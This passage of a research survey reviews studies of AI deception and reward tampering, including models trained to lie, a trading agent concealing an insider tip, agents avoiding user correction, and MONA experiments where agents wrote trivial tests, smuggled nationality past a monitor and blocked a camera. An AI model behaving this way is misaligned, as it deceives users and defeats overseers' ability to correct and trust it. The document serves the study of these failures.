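### Tests on language models

Ward and colleagues also tried their criteria on language models that had the goal of being evaluated as truthful, and report that the results can be used to mitigate deception. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* (Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up project that Ward supervised, shows in detail how such deception might arise. The researchers trained models to answer questions about short passages, using a judge that made systematic mistakes about fruit. They varied the share of fruit questions in training from none to all, then tested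 each model on about 2,800 new questions, half of them about fruit.

GPT-3.5 trained only on fruit questions answered 13 per cent of the test truthfully. Since half of the test was about other subjects, it must have answered at least 73 per cent of those questions falsely too. Putting two truthful examples in the prompt raised the truthful share to 27 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 15 to 48 per cent for the smaller Llama 2 7B. With mixed training data, larger models were better at limiting their falsehoods to fruit, where the judge would reward them. GPT-3.5 also tended to repeat its falsehoods when asked whether it was sure, though nobody had trained it to.

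A wrong answer could be an honest mistake, so Hofstätter and colleagues changed the passage to see whether the model believed what it said. When the passage said that apples are low in potassium, the trained GPT-3.5 answered that they are high in it, and when the passage said that they are high in potassium, the model denied that they are. A model that keeps contradicting the passage as it changes must be using the information it contradicts, so Hofstätter and colleagues call this lying. The test doesn't always give a clear answer, as one model called bananas green whatever the passage said, and in two follow-up scenarios its choices implied opposite beliefs about whether bananas are yellow. Hofstätter and colleagues say that they did not rigorously evaluate intent, the first condition of the definition.

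*The Reasons that Agents Act* tests intention in GPT-4 by adding the supposedly intended outcome to the prompt. A user who suspected a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to get emergency help. When the prompt said that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get him to seek help. (*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adapts the same definition for benchmarks of helpful, harmless and unethical intentions.)

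The method can also give badly wrong results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence plausibly drew GPT-4's attention to what the text was about, or increased the weight it put on avoiding harm, but a naive reading would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Researchers can fix the target's move in the war game without changing anything else, whereas adding a sentence to a prompt may change several things at once.

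Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise the related problem of telling strategic deception from a learned response. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may understand that its owner will think it needs the toilet, or may merely have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments on language models, varying the prompt to change what the model believes and observing how it then acts. They argue that researchers still lack examples of strategic deception clear enough to test a detector on.

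*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The model plays a trading system that has acted on an insider tip. Its manager asks whether it had non-public information, and the prompt states either that she already knows about the tip or that she knows only what the model reports. This resembles the step in the 2022 definition that tests whether the influence disappears when the target can see the truth. With no money at stake, the preference for concealing the tip was higher when the manager didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen.

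These averages combine results that varied widely with the wording of the question. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. A follow-up on how the prompt described the manager's belief was inconclusive. The models do respond to what the manager knows, which is some evidence that they conceal the tip because of its effect on her.

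Shkolnikov measured the models' preferences between answers before any answer was sampled. Language models usually choose their words by random sampling, so a model can produce a falsehood that it ranked below the truth. In a separate test about the contents of a log, about one in five sampled answers was false when the sampling settings allowed false answers. The definition concerns policies, and a single lie in a transcript is therefore weak evidence about the policy that produced it.

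Other work measures deception in ordinary tasks. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts a model as deceptive only if it deliberately tries to mislead and contradicts its own belief, and tests for this with logic questions that give it no reason to lie. Shkolnikov objects that lopsided errors on such questions may reflect limited ability, and that nothing shows what the model would gain by misleading anyone. *Deception in Dialogue* proposes a measure called belief misalignment, and *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue* reports that reinforcement learning with this measure significantly reduces deception. Training a model to avoid giving listeners mistaken beliefs could also address influence that occurs as a side effect, which a path-specific objective does not prevent.

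One of Shkolnikov's exploratory results suggests another limit to removing incentives. Telling the models to maximise returns made them more inclined to conceal the tip, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. For Gemma, with positively framed questions, the increase was 12 points when concealment protected the gains and 3 points when it forfeited them. The prompts did not convey the payoffs reliably in these conditions, so the comparison is tentative. But if a model conceals information partly because traders in its training text do, cutting the path from the listener's decision to the model's reward would not remove that part of its tendency to conceal.

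## Agents that learn their goal from a person they can influence

Unlike the signaller in the signalling games, an agent that learns its goal from a person's feedback can change its own payoffs, because the person decides what earns reward. Suppose a building agent works for a client who wants a garden shed. It earns 5 for building a shed if she asks for one, 10 for building a summer house if she asks for one, and nothing for a building she didn't ask for. With a little effort, it can persuade her to ask for a summer house. An agent that maximises reward will do so and earn 10.

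In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this feedback tampering and group it with cruder ways of changing a reward function, such as rewriting the program that computes it. Their definition of tampering depends on more than the agent's incentive. The designers first state the conditions under which they expect the reward function to end up right, such as that the agent doesn't avoid a user who wants to correct it. The agent tampers if it breaks one of these conditions, and the diagram shows whether it can gain by doing so.

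An agent can also get better feedback without changing what the person wants. *Challenges with Partial Observability of Human Evaluators in Reward Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while a person sees only part of what happens. The agent makes an error in each of two attempts but hides it in one. The person prefers that attempt, so training rewards the agent for hiding errors.

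### Optimising the current reward function

One remedy is to make the agent score every plan by the client's present request. Everitt and colleagues call this current reward function optimisation, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on agents that can rewrite their own code. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that step. At step $k$, the agent replaces the ordinary objective on the left with the one on the right:

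$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

While the client is asking for a shed, the builder scores a summer house at 0, so it gains nothing by changing her request.

But the agent's later actions will follow the user's later requests. An agent that takes this into account gains by preventing her from changing her mind, since a change would divert its future work from its present goal. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. The user corrects the mistake if the agent passes her square. Two other squares reverse the reward for rocks or for diamonds.

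| Agent | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | uses a switch so that both objects pay, then collects both |
| Current reward function, foresees changes in its own later goals | leaves the switches alone but avoids the user |
| Current reward function, assumes its goal will stay the same | neither avoids the user nor touches the switches |

The agent in the last row accepts correction because it plans on a false assumption, much as the recommender with the frozen preference model does. The learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent results. Everitt and colleagues report analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, may naturally ignore future changes of goal, while some variants of a related method, SARSA, may take them into account.

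An agent that accepts correction may still fail to prepare for it. It may push rocks into the goal area for a while and later have to push them out again. Similarly, a builder might pour foundations that fit only a shed on the morning its client is due to decide between the two buildings. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such agents may put themselves in a position where they cannot achieve a new goal.

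### Counterfactual and uninfluenceable reward functions

Designers can also score the agent by what the person would have asked for without its influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must maximise the reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. This agent can write the reward itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing. Everitt and colleagues similarly use the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. For the builder, this policy might be to wait silently for the client's request.

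Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can reveal the right reward function but not alter it. Let $h$ be the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and let $\mu$ range over the environments the agent might be in. The process is uninfluenceable if the probability it gives to each reward function $R$ has the form

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

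The agent learns which environment it is in, and the environment determines the reward function.

In the running example, a child asks a parent what career to pursue, and the answer becomes the child's goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the parents always agree, the child learns a fact by asking either of them. But if the mother says banker and the father says doctor, the child picks a career by picking which parent to ask.

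In a gridworld version, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the father stands closer than the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one, which pursues whatever goal the mother would name if asked. The table shows both learners' scores, measured by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its reward | Reward of the counterfactual learner |
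|---|---|---|---|
| mother banker, father doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| each answer independent and equally likely | asks the father and does as he says | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| both the same, either equally likely | asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner knows what the mother will say but still walks over to her, because only her spoken answer sets its goal. In the second row, it also knows the answer but avoids hearing it. Until it asks, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers, so going straight for the money has a nominal value of $0.5\times10-0.1=4.9$.

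In the third row, each parent is equally likely to name either career, so the learner cannot shift the average result by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process unriggable, and show that this weaker property isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn reward if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

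The counterfactual learner needs to know what the mother would have said. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can estimate this if the causal mechanisms that produce feedback work the same way in the real and the imagined world. The matchmaking game showed how the estimate can go wrong when the records contain too few people whom the agent left unchanged.

### When the client also helps with the work

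Suppose the builder can predict its client perfectly, and the designers score it by the request she would have made without its persuasion. The builder now earns 5 for a shed whether or not it has talked her into wanting something else. Since persuading her takes a small effort, the builder does better not to.

Now suppose that a client who has been talked into a summer house becomes so enthusiastic about building that she helps with whatever is being built. Her help raises the value of a shed from 5 to 6.

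| Plan | Her real request counts | Her original request counts | Original request counts, and she helps | She helps, but her state is held at its default everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Persuade her, then build a shed | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Persuade her, then build a summer house | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column of scores, the builder persuades her again. She ends up wanting a summer house and helping to build a shed. The designers cut the path from persuasion through her request to the reward, but not the path through her labour. This rerouted influence requires no errors in learning.

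Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. They give a different example of how this assumption can fail, in which an agent might change its reward function to convince others it is inclined to cooperate.

The last column removes the advantage by using the unpersuaded client in every equation, including the one for her labour. The resulting objective is path-specific, with the client's whole state of mind as the delicate state.

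### Asking about one action while taking another

These remedies require designers to predict people or to plan with a modified model of the future. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead changes how the agent collects feedback. A person rates individual actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the agent tries to get the best rating for its next action. In ordinary approval training, the agent learns from the rating of the action it has just performed, so if that action has tampered with the rating, the agent learns to tamper.

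In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It performs one, asks the person about the other, and learns only from her answer. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest rating of action $k$ in situation $s$, and let $c$ be the amount by which the performed action inflates all ratings. A policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, then makes an expected update proportional to

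$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k)+c)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]=\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]+\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)].$$

The expectations separate because $c$ depends on the performed action and $k$ was drawn independently of it. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. The tampering therefore has no effect on average.

Uesato and colleagues test this in a three-dimensional simulation where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. They count an episode as tampering if the feedback is ever wrong by more than 10. A program trained on the true rewards stands in for the human who rates actions.

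| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the blocks cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline agent in the last row gains nothing from moving the blocks, but the feedback they show is wrong in 6 per cent of its episodes, presumably because it bumps into them. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient reaches the same level, so most of its remaining tampering is probably a side effect. Approval without decoupling also reduces tampering a great deal. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't seek out the blocks, but it moves them when it meets them on the way to an apple. These results are averages over two training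 runs, whose tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points for every method except ordinary reinforcement learning.

Penalising detected tampering worked badly. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. When they trained an agent against the detector, the agent learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it did so without setting off the detector.

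The proof assumes that tampering inflates every rating equally. Pushing a block can satisfy this assumption, but persuasion usually doesn't. For example, talking the client into a summer house raises her opinion of summer houses, not of everything the agent might do. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it improves its own rating, and suspect that decoupling may still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions.

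A small calculation supports this. Suppose an agent either answers a user plainly or flatters him. He always rates plain answers at 1, and he rates flattery at 10 if the agent has just flattered him and at 0 otherwise. In ordinary approval training, he always rates flattery right after receiving it, so training favors it. With decoupling, an agent that flatters with probability $p$ gets an average rating of $10p$ when it asks about flattery. Training then makes flattery rarer if $p$ is below 0.1 and more common if $p$ is above 0.1. An agent that starts at $p = 0.5$ will therefore learn to flatter.

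*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggests having someone other than the participant evaluate the conversation. This would stop flattery that works only on its recipient, but not an argument that misleads anyone who reads it or an error that is hidden from the evaluator too.

### More than one agent or person

In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) point out that when several agents learn from people, one agent may gain by changing its own reward function, but also by manipulating what another agent learns, and so how that agent behaves.

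Suppose the client's neighbour has his own building agent and both agents need the only cement mixer in the street. The client's agent gains if the neighbour decides on a wooden fence instead of a wall, because the neighbour's agent then leaves the mixer free. Holding the client's state at its default doesn't remove this incentive, because the influence runs through the neighbour's wishes, the other agent's goal and the mixer.

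In reply to Ward's summary of the work, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked whether the proposed solution was temporary at best. He thought an agent would eventually learn all it could about the reward and then start manipulating the person it had targeted. Designers could protect the neighbour's wishes as well, but then the agent would also gain nothing by politely asking him to wait a week before starting his wall.

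People can steer an agent through feedback too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who misreport their preferences to pull a shared system towards what they want. The paper shows that one such person can cause the group arbitrarily large losses under existing methods. It also proves that, in the worst case, any method that removes the advantage of misreporting must perform $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is the number of people giving feedback. Cutting paths from the agent's decisions doesn't address misreporting, because the incentive to misreport is the people's, not the agent's.

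### Preferences that change

So far, the client's original wishes have been the standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* asks which of a person's preferences should count if they change over time. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. In his original state he rates being shown them at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he rates it at 100.

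The paper compares eight objectives. In the table, the "natural" influence-free path is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | rewards any influence that the person comes to endorse |
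| Initial reward | the person's at the start | can lock old preferences in, or make the person miserable by pursuing them |
| Natural shifts reward | the person's on the natural path | cannot credit improvements on that path, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Myopic reward | the person's now, one step ahead | can still favour influence with quick rewards, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | the one the designers consider correct | somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
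| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each moment, without leaving the natural path | often allows only inaction |
| ParetoUD | every one the person could come to hold | often allows only inaction |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob gives the agent a positive total from the third step, when his ratings add up to $-100+100+100=100$. Under final reward, one step is enough, because the converted Bob does the rating. Under initial reward, the agent leaves Bob alone if he starts out sceptical. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the agent keeps him one, and converts him back if he recovers by chance.

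Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help. The paper proves that if a person's preferences can change once and never change back, and the system can earn more reward per step on average from the changed person, real-time reward favours changing them when the system plans far enough ahead. But clickbait is attractive only when the system plans over a short period, because it gets a click now and loses the user's trust later.

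An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit is harder for methods that ignore changed preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement and would hate being one. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, although he then rates his life at −10 at every step. The natural shifts reward does the same, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. The paper also groups the method of Farquhar and colleagues under this reward.

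The assistant gains nothing from Derek's new aversion to poetry, which is a side effect, because his later opinions don't enter its score. Few people would call it manipulation to encourage someone to pursue his greatest ambition. It is harder to defend urging him on for years after he has come to hate it, but the assistant's objective treats both the same way.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid these failures by restricting what the system may do. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable") permits a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could reach, and only if no other such policy is better by some of these preferences and worse by none. For Bob, only inaction qualifies. The requirement also becomes stricter as the system becomes more persuasive. If the builder could turn its client against all building work, ParetoUD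 would forbid it to build the shed, even if it never tried to change her mind.

These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The paper also points out that changing an example's story but not its mathematics can make an influence look desirable instead of objectionable. According to the paper, designers will probably have to choose between favouring inaction and making contestable judgments about which influence is acceptable.

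### Accepting a change of mind, warning and teaching

An agent that optimises its current reward function and ignores future changes of goal easily accepts the person's change of mind, which isn't always what the person wanted. The same paper describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. An assistant that follows her current request orders the food, and one that follows her initial preferences refuses. Neither needs to influence her in this exchange, so the absence of an incentive to do so doesn't settle which request the assistant should follow.

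The counterfactual agent may ignore real corrections, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the client sees the half-built shed, realises that it will darken her kitchen, and asks the builder to stop. The builder finishes it anyway, because he follows what she would have wanted if he had waited silently. In that case she would have seen no half-built shed and would still want one. Everitt and colleagues suggest designing the agent not to resist changes to its learning process, so that the user can switch it to following her current requests. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

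Warnings are a harder case. Suppose the builder knows that the ground floods and would rot a shed, and that the client would choose a summer house on posts if she knew this too. If the score depends on her original, uninformed request, the builder earns 5 for the shed whether or not it warns her. Since warning her takes the same small effort as persuading her, the builder has no incentive to do either.

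Everitt and colleagues describe another design, direct learning, which would give the builder a reason to speak. A direct learner tries to satisfy what the person really wants and treats her feedback only as evidence of it. Under assumptions like those above, it can gain only better evidence by influencing her feedback. An informed client's answer is better evidence of what she wants, so the builder gains by telling her about the flooding before it asks. However, the designers have to specify how her answers relate to her real wishes, because the agent never observes those wishes directly. The agent might also press her for answers by unpleasant means, such as the forceful interrogation that Everitt and colleagues mention.

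The incentive-based definition counts this warning as manipulation, as it did the mathematics tutor's teaching, and removing the incentive would remove the warning too.

Suppose the builder gives the client an honest carpentry lesson, and she then helps, making the shed worth 6. The scores are the same as when the builder talked her into wanting a summer house, so holding her state at its default in every equation stops both the sales talk and the lesson.

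ParetoUD would allow the lesson, since a better shed is worth more to the original client and no less to the persuaded one. But it would also allow the sales talk, because persuading the client and then building a shed gives her original self 6 instead of 5, and her persuaded self, who doesn't care about sheds, loses nothing. ParetoUD rules out building the shed honestly without her help, because persuading her first is better for one self and worse for neither. The result changes only if being talked into things is a loss of more than 1 under her original preferences. The builder would then need to know both which building she wants and how much she minds being persuaded.

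## Language model agents trained one step at a time

Designers who use a path-specific objective to protect a client's state of mind have to single out that state in advance and estimate what it would have been without the agent. This is harder when an agent takes many actions in a row, as one that writes software does, because nobody can list everything it might tamper with on the way. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting everything that happens after the current action. The method, developed at Google DeepMind, trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Sebastian Farquhar also led the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives.

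### Reward hacking in one step and in several

An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking when one undesired action earns the high reward, and multi-step reward hacking when the high return requires at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it can react to.

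A chatbot can hack its reward in a single step, by agreeing with a user's mistake because he will rate the answer highly, or over several steps, by spending ten turns winning his trust so that he will believe a sales pitch in the eleventh.

Overseers find it harder to catch an agent exploiting its reward over many steps than in a single step. Early actions can weaken the evaluation of later ones, and a long sequence can lead to situations no human has seen before. Farquhar and colleagues compare the problem to move 37 of the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit the scoring, and the overseer may have no way to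 tell which.

### What the theorem removes

In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a_i$ that maximises the present reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with a single number from the overseer:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\;\longrightarrow\; r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. On the right, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings or a hand-written rule. Approval can be based on predictions any number of steps ahead, but it must not depend on what the action actually leads to.

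Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses $a_i$, it has an instrumental control incentive over the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has one over all of them. The proof applies the graphical criterion to one action at a time. In ordinary training, the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

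leads from the action through every later state to a reward that counts. Under MONA, later rewards are no longer utility nodes for $a_i$, and no later state leads to anything that is, so these paths end nowhere.

A path-specific objective protects a chosen variable at every step, including the present one, while MONA protects every variable but only from the next step onwards. The click recommender with the frozen preference model is an example of both. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a special case of MONA that drops the real reward and keeps only the approval, which here is predicted clicks.

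Under the theorem, the agent can still gain reward by making a human overseer think that an action will turn out well, which makes her belief a means to that reward. By the incentive-based definition, the agent can therefore still manipulate the overseer now, but MONA removes its incentive to prepare her for manipulation later.

### Writing tests, then code

Two of the three experiments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model that Google released in 2024. Both training methods use the same feedback and differ only in whether the reward for the second step also trains the first.

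In the programming experiment, the agent reads a problem, writes ten tests for a solution and then writes the solution. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rates the tests for validity and correctness, but is not told to check whether they cover the problem. The code's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. The model already solved such problems well, so to leave room for improvement in training, they told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution.

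After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests for its own code. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Later the ordinary agent settled on programs that always return one constant. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but it did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

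A small calculation with invented ratings and pass rates shows why. The rating of the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the code.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the tests, times 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Share of tests that the code passes | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.09 |

An ordinary agent compares the totals and writes trivial tests, and would do so even if the rater gave those tests zero. MONA trains the test-writing only on the top row, so the agent writes thorough tests to gain 0.01.

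That 0.01 matters a great deal, and in an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, who worked on MONA, explained where it probably came from. Filan had objected that trivial tests are correct too, so a rater who checks only correctness should score trivial and thorough tests alike and leave the agent indifferent between them. Lindner agreed that nothing in the reward would then favour thorough tests, though he expected that the model would not start out writing trivial ones. He also thought that the rater in the experiment had some bias towards comprehensive tests, regardless of its instructions. Nobody had run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

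A small penalty for delay broke the same kind of tie for the barging agent. Lindner considers the slightly biased rater realistic, because a human who cannot judge the tests properly would still find ten identical ones odd.

### Loan decisions with a monitor

In the loan experiment, the agent can hide information from an overseer. The agent reads a synthetic loan application and writes a summary that should leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. A separate language model monitors the summary and deducts up to 1 point for any reference to nationality. The agent gains 1 point if its decision matches the label and loses 1 point otherwise.

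Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicts the label every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it in 70 per cent of cases. An agent that goes by cash flow can therefore expect

$$0.7\times 1-0.3\times 1=0.4.$$

In five runs of ordinary training, the agent exceeded this score, although the monitor penalised almost nothing. The summaries conveyed nationality in a form the monitor did not detect. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the label the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 before and after the change, so its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

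To test whether this hack needs two steps, or whether the ordinary agent's slanted summaries would have swayed any reader, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash that had no training in the task. Early in the agent's training, the copy decided nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was exploiting habits that the model already had. Later, the agent did increasingly better than the copy, because it had learned to write summaries for itself to use in the second step and to interpret what it had written.

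### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment uses a gridworld small enough that the experimenters can vary how far ahead the agent plans. The board has 16 squares, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box delivered, so a camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can deliver both boxes if it first blocks the camera's view with one of them. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the move penalties total at most 0.5, and an agent that plans far enough ahead always gains by delivering the second box.

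An agent that planned one move ahead, with approval computed from a policy that behaves as intended, delivered one box and did not block the camera. Agents with longer planning horizons blocked it more often. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise it performed well without blocking the camera at some horizons. When the boxes let some light through, the agent needed two or three to cover the camera, and it could plan further ahead before it started blocking.

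Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used data that Google DeepMind had released to recompute the results of a version with a neural network. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of episodes, and the MONA agent in none.

A short horizon makes hacks less likely but cannot rule them out. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. They also note that an agent may carry out the first half of a hack because that half happens to be rewarded on its own, and then be in a position to complete it, as the barging agent was when pushing the person also earned it a coin. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because bad strategies that look good over a long period are hard to find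 without planning. This is plausible for elaborate schemes but less convincing for influence on people, since what pleases someone now often also makes them easier to sway later.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

It is hard to judge how useful an action will be later, and one shortcut is to let another model finish the task and check the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment, using an idea related to decoupled approval. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Because the frozen model never learns, the agent cannot develop a private code with it.

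The unwanted strategy still came back. The agent learned to write summaries that did not explicitly mention nationality but led the frozen model to use it, and changing the applicant's nationality once again changed the decisions.

This is rerouted influence. MONA closes the path from the summary through the agent's own later decision to the reward, but the shortcut opens another from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval. The theorem assumes that approval does not depend on what happens next, and the shortcut violates that assumption, so this case does not show that the theorem is wrong. It does not show that the definition is wrong either, since the new path is visible before training starts if the diagram includes the frozen model. In the matchmaking game, by contrast, the influence ran through a correlation in the training data that no arrow in the diagram represented.

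Farquhar and colleagues arrange the ways of producing approval in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | she misjudges the single action, and the agent can do only what she could do |
| predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | she misjudges the single action |
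| asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | the predictor foresees a hack and prices it in without telling her |
| finishes the task herself in a simulator | the agent steers her into completing a hack without noticing |
| lets the agent finish in a simulator | any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| waits for the real outcome | everything that goes wrong in ordinary training |

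They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

The fourth row describes influence on a person. Suppose the overseer takes over after the agent's first move and conscientiously finishes the task. The agent gets a higher reward if its first move gives her an idea that leads to a high score. It therefore has an incentive to influence her beliefs, even though she sees every step and takes most of them herself. Having a human in the loop doesn't remove this incentive if the reward depends on what the agent has led her to do.

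### What fits into a single step

MONA doesn't address hacks that need only one step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer from a list. The length penalty dealt with this because such programs are long. Farquhar and colleagues also name flattery as something MONA doesn't address, and there is no such simple remedy for it.

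Designers can choose smaller steps, which give the agent less room to trick its overseer in each one. Lindner told Filan that an agent has far more ways to do this over ten steps than in one. But influence on people is hard to split into smaller steps, because one message can be enough to mislead somebody and nobody can usefully rate half a message.

Filan also gave an example he credits to the researcher Richard Ngo. An AI system writes a book, and an overseer approves or rejects it paragraph by paragraph. After the first paragraph, she imagines how the book will continue. It will be pro-AI propaganda, but she either fails to notice this or notices mainly that the book will sell. Her approval then rewards the first step of a long plan, even though the training optimises only the reward for that paragraph.

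Lindner's general answer to such worries is that a hack would have to look at least as good to the overseer as honest work, and that the strategies a system tries first will mostly look strange. This answer fits the ten identical tests but fits persuasion less well, because an attempt to persuade someone fails if it looks strange to them.

These cases are consistent with the incentive-based definition. In all of them, the overseer's belief lies on a path from the agent's action to her approval, so the definition correctly implies that the agent may manipulate her.

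### An overseer who approves of manipulation

The definition does worse when the agent influences someone other than the overseer. In an example that is not from the paper, a sales agent writes messages to customers, and a sales manager reads each one before it goes out and scores it by the sales he expects. He knows that people buy when they think stock is running out, so he gives a false warning of shortage 8 points and an honest description 5. The agent learns to send the false warning.

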